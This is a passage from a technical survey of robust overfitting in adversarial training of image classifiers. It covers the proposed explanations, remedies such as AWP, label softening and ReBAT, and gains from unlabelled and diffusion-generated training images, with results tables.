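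In their simulation, Li and Li trained a network against an attack that could change only the signal, but they measured its accuracy with standard PGD, which can normally change the whole input. The network still classified all 20 training examples correctly under PGD.

Privacy research offers indirect evidence that adversarially trained networks memorize more than perturbations. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tried to infer from a network's outputs whether a given image had been in its training set. All six robust training methods they tested made this easier than ordinary training did. *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (2020) notes that this was true whether Song, Shokri and Mittal used the loss on attacked images or on unaltered ones. It is not obvious why a network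 that had memorized only perturbations would respond differently to unaltered training images than to unaltered images it had not been trained on.

A stricter test would run AutoAttack on the training images, since one of its four attacks uses no gradients. Some drop would be normal. On test images, Dong and colleagues' ResNet-18 scored three to five points lower under AutoAttack than under ten-step PGD. A similar drop on training images would mean that the network really had become robust around those images, and that the rest of the gap came from new images. A much larger drop would mean that PGD had overstated robust training accuracy, and that the network's apparent failure on new images was partly a failure to resist attacks it had not trained against.

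## 2020 to 2026: other explanations of the decline and the remedies they led to

Memorization is consistent with much of the evidence, but it does not explain why fitting some training images more closely should make a network less robust on new ones. Since 2020, researchers have proposed at least seven explanations, and most of them led to a remedy.

A remedy can reduce the drop in robust accuracy from the best checkpoint to the final one, or it can raise the best checkpoint's accuracy above what early stopping gives. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, measured both effects for several remedies on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. In their runs, ordinary PGD training had 47.51% robust accuracy at its best checkpoint and 42.31% at its final one. A remedy therefore beats early stopping only if its best checkpoint scores above about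 47.5% under the same attack.

### Sharp minima

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020) linked robust overfitting to sharp minima of the loss, where a small change to the parameters raises the loss steeply.

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and moved its parameters in random directions at various points in training. After each move, they generated new adversarial images and measured the loss on them. The loss surface stayed flat until robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 103, then grew sharper as the robust generalization gap widened to 41 points by the end of training. Earlier researchers had missed this link because they attacked the images only once, before moving the parameters, and those images were less effective against the altered network. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021)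 confirmed with their own measures that flatness decreases during robust overfitting.

Wu and colleagues' remedy, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), attacks the parameters as well as the images. For each batch, the training program first attacks the images with PGD. It then looks for a change v to the parameters θ that raises the average loss on the attacked batch:

v ← project( v + η₂ × ‖θ‖ × g / ‖g‖ )

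Here g is the gradient of that loss with respect to v, and η₂ is a step size. The projection keeps the length of v in each layer to at most γ times the length of that layer's parameters, with γ usually 0.005 or 0.01. Finally, the program updates the parameters using the gradient at the altered point:

θ ← (θ + v) − η × (gradient at θ + v) − v

The two v terms cancel, so the network keeps its own parameters but takes the step that would most help the damaged version.

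Suppose a network with one parameter has two minima, one sharp and one flat. At distance s from each minimum, the loss is 0.01 + 100s² for the sharp one and 0.05 + s² for the flat one. Ordinary training favors the sharp minimum because its loss is lower. If AWP's weight perturbation v can move the parameter by 0.1, the losses become 1.01 and 0.06, so AWP favors the flat minimum.

One step is enough to compute v, and it adds about 8% to the training time. Under 20-step PGD, AWP raised the best checkpoint's accuracy from 52.79% to 55.39% and the final checkpoint's from 44.44% to 54.73%. In Wang and colleagues' AutoAttack comparison, it reached 50.09% at its best and 49.85% at the end, a gain of 2.6 points over early stopping. It worked less well on SVHN, where accuracy under PGD still fell by more than three points after the peak.

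Random changes to the parameters did not work because they had to be about 200 times as large to flatten the loss surface as much, and changes of that size made the network hard to train.

However, flatness alone does not make a network robust. Of the methods Wu and colleagues compared, early stopping gave the flattest surface but not the highest robust test accuracy, because the network reached only about 60% robust accuracy on its training images. Their account also does not explain why adversarial training ends up in sharp minima when ordinary training mostly avoids overfitting.

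### Over-confident predictions

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, tried to smooth both the network's predictions and its parameters. To smooth the predictions, they used self-distillation. They trained a teacher network, then trained a student network of the same design to match both the teacher's probabilities and the labels.

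The program divides the network's scores by a number called the temperature, T, before converting them to probabilities, and a higher T makes those probabilities softer. For example, scores of 4, 2 and 0 for three classes become probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2% at T = 1, but 67%, 24% and 9% at T = 2. Training on the softer probabilities puts less pressure on the student to become fully confident about an ambiguous image.

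To smooth the parameters, Chen and colleagues averaged them over the course of training. A common version keeps a second copy φ of the parameters and updates it at each step:

φ ← γ × φ + (1 − γ) × θ

Here, γ is a number close to 1 that sets how slowly the copy changes. The copy does not affect training and adds almost no computation.

Chen and colleagues reported that the combination raised robust accuracy by 0.22 to 2.03 percentage points and clean accuracy by 3.72 to 6.68 across five datasets. They also tested the method against attacks computed on other networks, to check that it had not just hidden the gradients.

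Later tests measured the effects of weight averaging and self-distillation separately. In Wang and colleagues' runs, averaging alone raised the best checkpoint's accuracy under AutoAttack to 49.89%, but accuracy then fell to 43.83%, a slightly larger drop than without averaging. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) explains that accuracy falls because, after the learning-rate cut, the average includes more and more parameters from the overfitted network. In a separate test, self-distillation alone, with Chen and colleagues' suggested settings, reduced the fall to 2.4 points. With both methods, accuracy reached 49.82% and ended at 49.37%.

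This supports the idea that overconfidence contributes to the decline. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (Wu, Wang and Chen, 2024) also found that robust networks tend to give smoother, better calibrated predictions. But the explanation is incomplete, because ordinary training uses the same one-hot labels without a similar decline.

### Low-quality training images

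In *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) traced the decline to particular training images. They scored each image by its learning stability, the share of epochs in which the network classified it correctly under attack. Images ranked similarly across different random starts, training methods and network designs, so the ranking mostly reflects the images themselves.

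Dong and colleagues called the images with low scores low-quality. Most of these were ambiguous rather than mislabelled, and even people had trouble identifying some of them after an attack. The researchers split CIFAR-10 into a high-quality half and a low-quality half, each with the same number of images from each class. Adversarial training caused almost no robust overfitting on the high-quality half but a lot on the low-quality half. In ordinary training, however, the low-quality half gave higher clean accuracy, which agrees with Feldman's argument that unusual images are useful when there is no attack.

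They then removed images from the full training set, starting with the lowest scores. The fall disappeared after they removed about 30% of the images with PGD training and about 50% with TRADES. Removing the same number of images at random left a clear fall, so the smaller dataset was not why it disappeared.

This remedy does little to raise peak robust accuracy. Removing only the worst images raised the best AutoAttack accuracy slightly on CIFAR-10, and removing up to 40% of images lowered it by less than a point. When Dong and colleagues removed low-quality images, the difference between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack shrank, so these images had also made PGD results less trustworthy.

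### Label noise created by the attack

One-hot labels may do more harm in adversarial training than in standard training, because an attack can make a clear image ambiguous while its label stays the same. Dong, Liu and Shang treat this mismatch between image and label as a form of label noise.

If the attacked versions of a group of cat pictures look like cats only 90% of the time, labelling them all "cat" makes at least 10% of the labels wrong. Dong and colleagues proved a lower bound on this label noise. Its main term is proportional to ε × (1 − q), where ε is the attack size and q is the average probability that the original images belong to their labelled classes. Larger attacks and more ambiguous images therefore create more noise, which would explain why the fall in robust accuracy depends on both.

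To test the idea without adversarial training, they attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an already robust network, and then trained a new network on this fixed set in the ordinary way. At ε = 16/255, the new network clearly overfitted. When they instead added random noise of up to 80/255, which should not push an image towards any particular class, the network did not overfit. Overfitting therefore does not require attacks that adapt to the network as it trains, and it depends more on the direction of the change to the images than on its size.

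Their remedy takes softer labels from a network that has already gone through adversarial training. It mixes that network's probabilities with the original label, using the temperature and proportions that best predict the labels of attacked held-out images. On CIFAR-10 this gave a temperature of 1.47 and a weight of 80% on the network's probabilities. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 47.35% to 49.05% at the best checkpoint and from 41.42% to 48.80% at the final one. The drop from the best checkpoint to the final one was therefore 0.25 points, about a tenth of the drop with Chen and colleagues' fixed settings.

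*NoiLIn* (2021) reports that randomly changing some labels during adversarial training largely prevented robust overfitting and slightly raised peak robust accuracy. This need not contradict Dong and colleagues' account, because the wrong labels changed throughout training and the network could not memorize them. Averaged over many epochs, they resemble a soft label. The noise that Dong and colleagues describe comes from giving an image the same over-confident label every time. *Soften to Defend* (2024) also links robust overfitting to memorizing noisy labels, and likewise replaces hard labels with softer ones.

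### Images with a small loss

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about which images are harmful. They noticed that when the attack was weak, nearly all training images had a small loss and robust accuracy did not decline, whereas when it was strong, the losses were spread widely. They therefore trained networks without the images whose loss fell in certain ranges.

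Removing small-loss images from the start of training stopped the fall in robust accuracy, but removing large-loss images at around epoch 100 did not. Yu and colleagues then separated the images whose loss was already small before the learning-rate cut at epoch 100 from those whose loss became small afterwards, and found that the later group caused most of the harm.

"Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond" suggests that as the network becomes more robust, the attack gets too weak to make some images challenging, and that fitting these images further harms robust accuracy. The paper's remedy, minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT), makes it harder to fit any image whose loss is below a threshold. On CIFAR-10 the threshold is 1.5, which corresponds to a 22% probability for the correct label, so the images below it include many that the network is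 still far from certain about.

One version of MLCAT scales small losses up to the threshold. It raised the best accuracy under 20-step PGD from 52.29% to 56.90%, but lowered it under AutoAttack from 47.99% to 28.12%. Most of its apparent robustness came from making PGD less effective. The other version applies AWP using only the small-loss images. Its best accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.70%, 2.7 points higher than early stopping, and its final accuracy was 50.32%.

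### Whether both removal results can be right

Dong and colleagues stopped the decline in robust accuracy by removing images that are hard to learn, and Yu and colleagues stopped it by removing images with a low loss. These can be the same images, because a learning-stability score covers the whole training run while an image's loss changes from epoch to epoch. A hard image may have a large loss at epoch 90 and a small one at epoch 150 because the network has memorized it in between.

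Yu and colleagues found that the harmful images were mainly those whose loss became small after epoch 100. Lee, Lee and colleagues found that networks begin to memorize the hardest training images at the same stage.

Dong and colleagues deleted a fixed set of images before training. Yu and colleagues' program instead skips an image only in batches where its loss is below the threshold, and uses it again if its loss rises. Their method therefore never pushes the loss on any image far below the threshold, so it can keep the network from memorizing hard images without having to identify them first.

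Yu and colleagues found that removing the large-loss images at epoch 100 did not help, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that hard images cause the decline. Perhaps they removed too few, since Dong and colleagues had to remove about 30% of the images to end the fall. Loss at a single point in training also indicates difficulty less reliably than a record of the whole run, so many hard images with middling losses could have stayed in the training set.

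Both results can therefore be right, because hard images probably cause most of the damage, and they cause it when the network finally fits them. A direct test would be to count how many of the images with small loss late in training have low learning-stability scores.

### Imbalance between the attacker and the classifier

To explain why networks start to fit these images when they do, Wang and colleagues treat adversarial training as a contest between the attack and the training program. At a high learning rate the two stay in balance, and robust accuracy levels off. Cutting the rate lets the network fit finer details, so it can memorize the attacked images faster than the attack can find new weaknesses.

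Their explanation relies on non-robust features, patterns that help identify a class but that an attacker can easily add or remove. Suppose the attack adds a faint dog pattern to a picture of a cat. After the learning-rate cut, the network memorizes the correct label for this picture and so learns to associate the dog pattern with cats. An attacker can then make the network classify a new picture of a dog as a cat by strengthening the dog pattern already in it.

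If this explanation is right, a network that often mistook attacked cats for dogs in training before the learning rate was cut should more often mistake attacked dogs for cats on test images afterwards. Wang and colleagues found this correlation across classes. It grew steadily after the cut and stayed close to zero in a run without one. Larger cuts also caused larger falls in robust accuracy.

In their runs, robust accuracy began to fall whenever they cut the learning rate, and did not fall if they never cut it. But Rice and colleagues saw the decline begin on SVHN before any cut, and Dong and colleagues saw it at a constant learning rate in much longer runs. A cut is therefore not necessary for the decline, but it probably speeds it up.

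Wang and colleagues also found that the fall is largest when ε is about 10/255 and gets smaller above that. They argue that a very strong attack can still match the network after the cut. Their result qualifies the earlier finding, from experiments at limits up to 8/255, that larger perturbations cause larger falls.

The proposed remedy, ReBAT, cuts the learning rate by less than usual and adds a penalty when the network's predictions differ from those of its weight-averaged copy. The copy acts as a teacher that improves during training. ReBAT reached 51.13% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint and 51.22% at the end of training. A version that also strengthens the training attack after the learning rate cut reached 51.49%, but lowered clean accuracy from about 82% to 79%.

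ReBAT's best checkpoint is 3.6 points above early stopping, but averaging alone accounts for 2.4 of them. The gain is therefore only modest evidence for the contest explanation, and weaker evidence than the mirrored errors. ReBAT seems to make long training useful again. When it was combined with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, final accuracy rose from 50.22% after 200 epochs to 51.32% after 500.

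### Features shared between classes

Wei and colleagues looked at which features a network stops using. Wheels, for example, appear on both automobiles and trucks, so they help rule out the other eight CIFAR-10 classes but also raise the score for "truck" on a picture of an automobile. With one-hot labels, any probability given to "truck" adds to the loss. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels and more on features that only automobiles have.

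To measure this, Wei and colleagues calculated how much each feature in the network's last layer contributed to the correct class's score on attacked test images. They averaged these contributions within each class, computed the cosine similarity between the averages for every pair of classes, and summed the positive values. The total rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 25.6 at the best checkpoint, then fell to 9.0 by the end of training. Divided by the 90 ordered pairs of classes, the total fell from about 0.28 per pair at the best checkpoint to 0.10 at the end.

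The pattern also fits Wang and colleagues' finding about very large attacks. At ε = 16/255, the total peaked at only 17.5 and fell to 8.4, so the network had fewer shared features to lose.

Wei and colleagues supported their account with a simple mathematical model of three classes. In this model, adversarial training drops the shared features entirely above a certain attack size, even though using them would always improve accuracy under attack. Softer labels raise that threshold. In their experiments, self-distillation also preserved most of the similarity between classes.

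They offer a reason why existing remedies work but do not propose a new one. Their evidence is mostly correlational. The similarity fell to 2.1 after catastrophic overfitting, which has a different cause, so the loss of shared features may be a result of lost robustness rather than the reason for it. Training a network to keep its shared features while using one-hot labels would be a stronger test.

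### Why a robust teacher can fail

Even if soft labels help, a more robust teacher often does not produce a more robust student. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (May 2026), Lee and Chung attribute this to images that a student cannot learn robustly.

They trained 60 networks of each design, using six training methods with ten random starts each, and tested each network's most robust checkpoint on the training images. All 60 ResNet-18 networks failed under attack on the same 5,217 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The number was 8,979 for MobileNet-V2, a smaller design, and 1,559 for a wide residual network. Whether an image is "unlearnable" in this sense therefore depends on the network as well as the image.

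A large teacher may classify such an image confidently by using features that the student cannot represent. The student can match that confidence only by memorizing irrelevant details. Lee and Chung proved this for a two-layer network that cannot detect one of the useful features in its data. The student memorizes noise and misclassifies about half or more of new examples under attack if its teacher is confident, but the student's robust error approaches zero if the teacher is uncertain about the examples the student cannot learn. Like Li and Li, Lee and Chung assume that the training attack cannot alter the noise.

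To test this on photographs, they replaced up to 20% of a set of learnable CIFAR-10 images with unlearnable ones. Robust overfitting got worse as they replaced more images, in PGD training and in training with a confident teacher, but not with an uncertain teacher. This is further evidence that hard images cause the decline.

They then compared two robust teachers across five distillation methods. They measured each teacher's uncertainty on unlearnable images by the entropy of its predictions, which ranges from 0 (complete certainty) to 2.30 (an even split between ten classes).

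| Teacher's entropy on unlearnable images | Average fall in robust accuracy after the peak | Average final AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.059 | 7.23 points | 40.68% |
| 1.882 | 0.53 points | 50.59% |

The two teachers may differ in other ways, but the pattern also held across a larger collection of published networks. The student's robust accuracy correlated positively with the teacher's entropy on these images and negatively with the teacher's own AutoAttack accuracy.

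This also helps explain why self-distillation reduced the student's overfitting when the teacher was saved at its most robust checkpoint, but worsened it when the teacher was saved at the end of training, after it had memorized the hard images.

### Which remedies raise the peak

The table compares the explanations by their remedies' AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with ResNet-18-type networks. "Gain" is how much the best checkpoint improves on early-stopped PGD training in the same set of experiments. For MLCAT and the label-noise remedy, both figures come from the papers that introduced those remedies.

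| Explanation | Prediction | Test | Remedy | Gain in points | Remaining fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp minima | Flatter minima narrow the gap | Worst-case parameter changes helped; random ones did not | AWP | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Over-confidence | Softer predictions reduce the fall | Self-distillation reduced it; averaging alone did not | Self-distillation and averaging | 2.3 | 0.5 |
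| Low-quality images | Removing them ends the fall | Removing 30% did; random removal did not | Removing images | Slight | About 0 |
| Label noise from the attack | A fixed set of attacked images causes overfitting | It did; random noise did not | Automatically softened labels | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Small-loss images | Ignoring them ends the fall | It did; removing large-loss images did not | MLCAT with AWP | 2.7 | 0.4 |
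| Imbalance | Test errors mirror earlier training errors | They did after the learning-rate cut | ReBAT | 3.6 | None |
| Loss of shared features | Classes share fewer features after the peak | Similarity fell from 25.6 to 9.0 | None new | – | – |

Removing low-quality images mainly stops the fall in robust accuracy and improves little on early stopping. Weight averaging alone raises the peak by 2.4 points but leaves a six-point fall, so it still needs early stopping. The other remedies raise the peak and stop the fall. Their exact order means little because the early-stopped baselines range from 47.35% to 47.99%, so a half-point difference between two remedies could come from the training set-up.

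The explanations overlap. Those based on low-quality images, noisy labels and over-confidence all describe training that forces a network to be certain about ambiguous images, and the small-loss and imbalance explanations describe when it becomes certain. The explanations based on sharp minima and lost shared features describe the resulting network. The removal experiments and the fixed-set test are the strongest evidence about causes, because they changed one suspected factor and included a control.

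None of these remedies comes near to closing the robust generalization gap. The best of them reaches only about 51% accuracy under AutoAttack with a ResNet-18. Wu and colleagues' results with wide networks suggest that extra data helps more. AWP raised AutoAttack accuracy from 52.60% to 54.04% without extra images, while a method that used additional unlabelled images reached 59.53%. Adding AWP to that method raised accuracy by only another half a point.

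## 2019 to 2026: training with unlabelled and generated images

### Half a million unlabelled photographs

If a shortage of data holds back robust accuracy, as Schmidt and colleagues' theorem suggests, more training images should raise it. Labelling hundreds of thousands of photographs by hand is expensive, but in 2019 two groups found that the extra images don't need human labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, started from the fact that ordinary training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images already gives a classifier with about 96% clean accuracy. That classifier has no robustness, but it can label new images for a network that will. Their method has three steps:

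1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to guess labels for the unlabelled images. Researchers call these guesses pseudo-labels.
3. Train a new network on both sets with TRADES.

They took the extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection of web pictures that CIFAR-10 came from. Most of its pictures show things outside the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so they trained a separate classifier with an eleventh class for everything else. They kept the 50,000 highest-scoring pictures for each of the ten classes, leaving out any that closely resembled a test image.

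With these 500,000 extra images, a wide residual network reached 62.5% robust accuracy under the strongest PGD attack Carmon and colleagues could find, compared with 55.4% for Zhang and colleagues' original TRADES network. Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. But extra images alone do not improve robustness. When Carmon and colleagues trained on the same 550,000 images without adversarial training, the network had 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

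They used SVHN to measure how much robust accuracy is lost by training with guessed labels (pseudo-labels) instead of true ones, because the dataset includes 531,000 extra labelled training images. At ε = 4/255, a network trained on the 73,000 core images had 75.3% robust accuracy under PGD. Adding the extra images with pseudo-labels raised this to 86.0%, and adding them with true labels raised it to 86.4%.

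### Why correct labels matter so little

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, independently proposed nearly the same method and explained why it tolerates wrong labels. Most of the images that an adversarially trained network gets wrong under attack are ones it labels correctly when they are unaltered. To fix these errors, the network only has to give the same answer throughout the perturbation set, and it can learn to do that from an image with a wrong label. In one experiment, making half of the pseudo-labels wrong at random lowered robust accuracy by less than ten points.

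Both groups also proved that all the extra data robustness requires can be unlabelled in Schmidt and colleagues' model of two overlapping clouds. A classifier trained on one labelled example labels about a constant times ε²√d further examples, and averaging these gives a robust classifier.

The proof works because wrong labels shrink the signal without changing its direction. Multiplying each example by its pseudo-label and averaging gives weights of

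w = c × θ + noise

where c is the share of correct pseudo-labels minus the share of wrong ones. If 90% are correct, c is 0.8. Multiplying all of a linear classifier's weights by 0.8 changes none of its answers, so the only harm is that the noise is now larger relative to the signal. If the errors were random, about 1/0.8² = 1.6 times as many examples would make up for this. With only two-thirds of the pseudo-labels correct, c would be 1/3 and the learner would need nine times as many.

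Carmon and colleagues showed that if half of the unlabelled examples are irrelevant, the learner needs twice as many relevant ones as it would if all were relevant, and so four times as many examples in total. On CIFAR-10, they still found a clear gain when half of the added images were random web pictures.

Uesato and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 were more mixed. They tested their networks with MultiTargeted, a version of PGD that tries each wrong label in turn. Their best network had 56.30% robust accuracy, compared with 52.58% for TRADES, but it was about three times as deep. At equal depth, adding 200,000 web images raised robust accuracy by only 0.77 points, compared with 5.07 points under a weaker 20-step attack. Adding 500,000 images lowered robust accuracy to 48.99%, which they attributed to pictures that did not belong to any CIFAR-10 class. Carmon and colleagues also used 500,000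 images from the same collection but got much better results, perhaps because their eleventh class filtered out more of the irrelevant ones.

### From web photographs to generated images

By late 2020, the best CIFAR-10 network had 65.87% robust accuracy when trained with 500,000 extra web images, compared with 57.14% for the same design without them. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) confirmed that these images also stop robust overfitting. With them, the robust test accuracy of a WRN-28-10 (a wide residual network with 28 layers and 36 million parameters) did not fall after the learning-rate cut.

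The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew the collection because it contained offensive pictures, and many datasets have no similar source of extra images. Rebuffi and colleagues therefore tried generated images. They compared three generative models, all trained only on CIFAR-10's training images. They generated a million images with each model and labelled them with an ordinary classifier.

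Only the images from DDPM, an early diffusion model, prevented robust overfitting. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. It can produce an image that was not in its training set by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

Training with the million DDPM images raised the WRN-28-10's robust accuracy from 54.44% to 60.73%, measured with a mix of attacks that gives almost the same figures as AutoAttack. The 500,000 web photographs raised it to 63.05%, so the gain from the generated images was nearly three-quarters as large. A much larger network, the WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters, reached 63.58% with the generated images and 64.20% when Rebuffi and colleagues also used CutMix.

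In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) then generated 100 million images with DDPM and trained for 2,000 epochs. The WRN-70-16 reached 66.10%, slightly more than it had with web photographs. A ResNet-18 reached 58.50%, compared with 50.64% without generated images. None of the remedies for robust overfitting had raised a ResNet-18 much above 51%.

The gain was far smaller on ImageNet, which already has more than a million training images. Five million generated images raised a large network's robust accuracy from 44.44% to 45.30% and made no significant difference to a smaller one.

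### A better diffusion model

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023; not the group that proposed ReBAT) kept most of Rebuffi and colleagues' method but replaced DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model. Their version of EDM is class-conditional, so it takes a class as input and generates an image of that class. The class serves as the image's label, and no classifier has to guess one.

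For their set of one million CIFAR-10 images, they generated 500,000 images per class. They scored each image by the confidence of an ordinary classifier with 96.15% clean accuracy and kept the top fifth of each class. For larger sets they kept every image.

Each training batch is 30% real and 70% generated images when one million generated images are available, and 20% real and 80% generated when there are more. An epoch is always 50,000 images, however many are available, so with one million generated images it contains 15,000 real images and 35,000 generated ones. An epoch therefore takes the same amount of computation with 50 million generated images as with none.

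The table gives results for the WRN-70-16 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The last column, calculated from the mix and the number of epochs, is the average number of times training uses each generated image.

| Generated images | Epochs | Batch size | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Uses per generated image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 400 | 512 | 91.98% | 65.54% | 14 |
| 5 million | 800 | 512 | 92.58% | 67.92% | 6.4 |
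| 50 million | 2,000 | 1,024 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 1.6 |

The network in the last row was the first to pass 70% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without outside data. Robust accuracy rose five points from the first row to the last, but training also became five times as long and the batches twice as large, so the extra images were not the only cause.

Wang and colleagues' experiments with the smaller WRN-28-10 help separate these effects. At 400 epochs, going from one million to 50 million generated images raised AutoAttack accuracy by only 1.2 points, from 63.35% to 64.53%. A run of that length uses only 14 million generated images, so most of the 50 million go unused. With 20 million images available, training for 2,400 epochs instead of 400 raised accuracy by about 3.5 points.

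Longer training helps only if there are enough images. Without generated images, going from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the robust accuracy of even the best checkpoint from 54.57% to 53.13%. More images also seem to help more in longer runs. Robust accuracy was 0.7 points higher with five million images than with one million after 400 epochs, and 1.4 points higher after 800, with equal batch sizes in each comparison. Later runs used 300 to 500 million images.

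### The end of the late decline

Wang and colleagues write that data from EDM "eliminates robust overfitting". To test this, they trained the WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs with different numbers of generated images, and compared the final checkpoint with the one that did best on held-out images. Both accuracies in the table were measured under AutoAttack.

| Generated images | Best epoch | Accuracy at best epoch | Final accuracy | Change in points |
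|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% | −9.08 |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% | −6.86 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% | −5.43 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% | −0.80 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% | +0.01 |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% | +0.15 |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.53% | 64.51% | −0.02 |

The decline shrinks steadily as images are added, and the best checkpoint moves towards the end of the run. From 500,000 images upwards there is no decline, so early stopping makes no difference. With 20 million images, the best and final checkpoints stayed within 0.3 points of each other even in a run of 2,400 epochs. This strongly supports the paper's statement, at least for CIFAR-10 and runs of this length.

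The robust generalization gap remained after the decline disappeared. Without generated images, the gap was nearly 60 points at the end of training. Adding them narrowed it by lowering robust accuracy on the training images and raising it on the test images. The WRN-28-10's gap stopped narrowing beyond 500,000 images, which Wang and colleagues attributed to the network's limited size. Clean accuracy also remains much higher than robust accuracy. The best WRN-70-16 correctly labels 93.25% of unaltered test images and 70.69% under AutoAttack, so the attack still changes about 2,256 of its 10,000 answers from right to wrong.

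### How a generator can help without new data

These generators learned only from the 50,000 images that the classifier already had. In the two-cloud model they could add nothing, because Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound applies to every learning algorithm, including one that first trains a generator and then learns from its output. The gains on CIFAR-10 therefore suggest that earlier methods had not used all the information in those images, and they show that the size of the dataset did not limit robust accuracy to the 47% reached in 2018.

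Gowal and colleagues argue that generated images help because they are plausible without being near-copies of the training images. They used features computed by another network to find each new image's nearest neighbour. For blends made with Mixup, the nearest neighbour was a training image 90% of the time and a test image only 4% of the time. For DDPM images, it was a training image 29% of the time, an unseen test image 29% of the time, and otherwise another generated image. The ordinary classifier can usually label these images correctly, and adversarial training then makes the network robust around them too.

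Even a crude image generator can help raise robust accuracy. For each class, Gowal and colleagues fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the pixel values of its 5,000 training images and drew new images from it. The new images were extremely blurry, but training on batches with 20% of these images and 80% real ones still raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points.

To explain this, they proved that a network of unlimited size can learn to be as robust from generated images as from real ones if three conditions hold:

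- The classifier that supplies the labels is right on every realistic image.
- The generator never produces adversarial examples for that classifier.
- The generator has some chance of producing images close to any realistic one.

The generator may then produce realistic images only rarely, provided it sometimes does. A network of limited size has less capacity to fit unrealistic images as well, so the generator must match the real distribution more closely. Real classifiers don't meet the first condition, but falling short of it seems to reduce the benefit only gradually. DDPM images labelled by a classifier that was only 74.47% accurate still raised the WRN-28-10's robust accuracy to 58.15%.

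Researchers usually measure how closely generated images match real ones by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), where lower is better. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with a million images from each of five generators, using the best mix of real and generated images for each:

| Generator | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.44% |
| Normal distribution for each class | 117.62 | 55.37% |
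| VDVAE | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 60.73% |

StyleGAN2 has a better FID than DDPM, but training on its images gives a less robust classifier, so FID does not fully measure how useful generated images are for adversarial training. StyleGAN2's images were closer to the training set than to the test set, which may mean that it had memorized some training images, but the difference was only one percentage point.

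FID is a better guide to robust accuracy when the images come from a single generative model. When Wang and colleagues generated images with EDM in five denoising steps, the FID was 35.54 and the classifier reached 57.78% accuracy under AutoAttack. With ten steps, accuracy was already 62.81%. With 20 steps, the FID was 1.82 and accuracy was 63.35%.

Generated images may also help by giving the network less opportunity to memorize, which fits the evidence on memorization. The 50-million run used each generated image fewer than two times on average, while a standard run used each real image 200 times. Late in training, the network could then lower its loss mainly by learning patterns that many images share. This would explain why robust accuracy fell on the training images while it rose on the test images. It can't be the whole explanation, because the 50-million run still used each real image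 about 400 times.

Generated images still help much more when the generator has learned from additional real images. Tiny ImageNet is a dataset of 100,000 small images from 200 of ImageNet's classes. Wang and colleagues generated a million images with a version of EDM trained only on Tiny ImageNet, and robust accuracy rose from 21.56% to 23.40%. With a version trained on all of ImageNet, it rose to 31.30%. The two runs used different mixes of real and generated images, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of about eight points. A shortage of real images therefore seems to limit robust accuracy on this dataset, although making better use of existing images also helps.

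### Using what the diffusion model has learned

A diffusion model may also hold useful information that its images do not pass on. To remove noise from a picture of a frog, it has to compute internal features that describe the frog. In February 2026, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, used these features as an extra training signal. During adversarial training, the program gives the attacked image to the classifier and a slightly noisy copy of the original to a frozen diffusion model. It then adds a term to the loss:

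total loss = adversarial training loss − λ × similarity(classifier's features, diffusion model's features)

This is the cosine similarity, computed after a small extra network converts the classifier's features to the same form as the diffusion model's. Huang and colleagues set λ to 1.2. The diffusion model is used only during training, so it doesn't slow the finished classifier.

On CIFAR-10, they used the same EDM model that had generated the images. The table compares AutoAttack accuracy with and without the extra term. ViT-B/2 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of small patches.

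| Network | Generated images | Without the extra term | With it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | None | 55.27% | 57.71% | 2.44 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 63.35% | 64.09% | 0.74 |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31% | 67.86% | 0.55 |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 71.31% | 72.03% | 0.72 |

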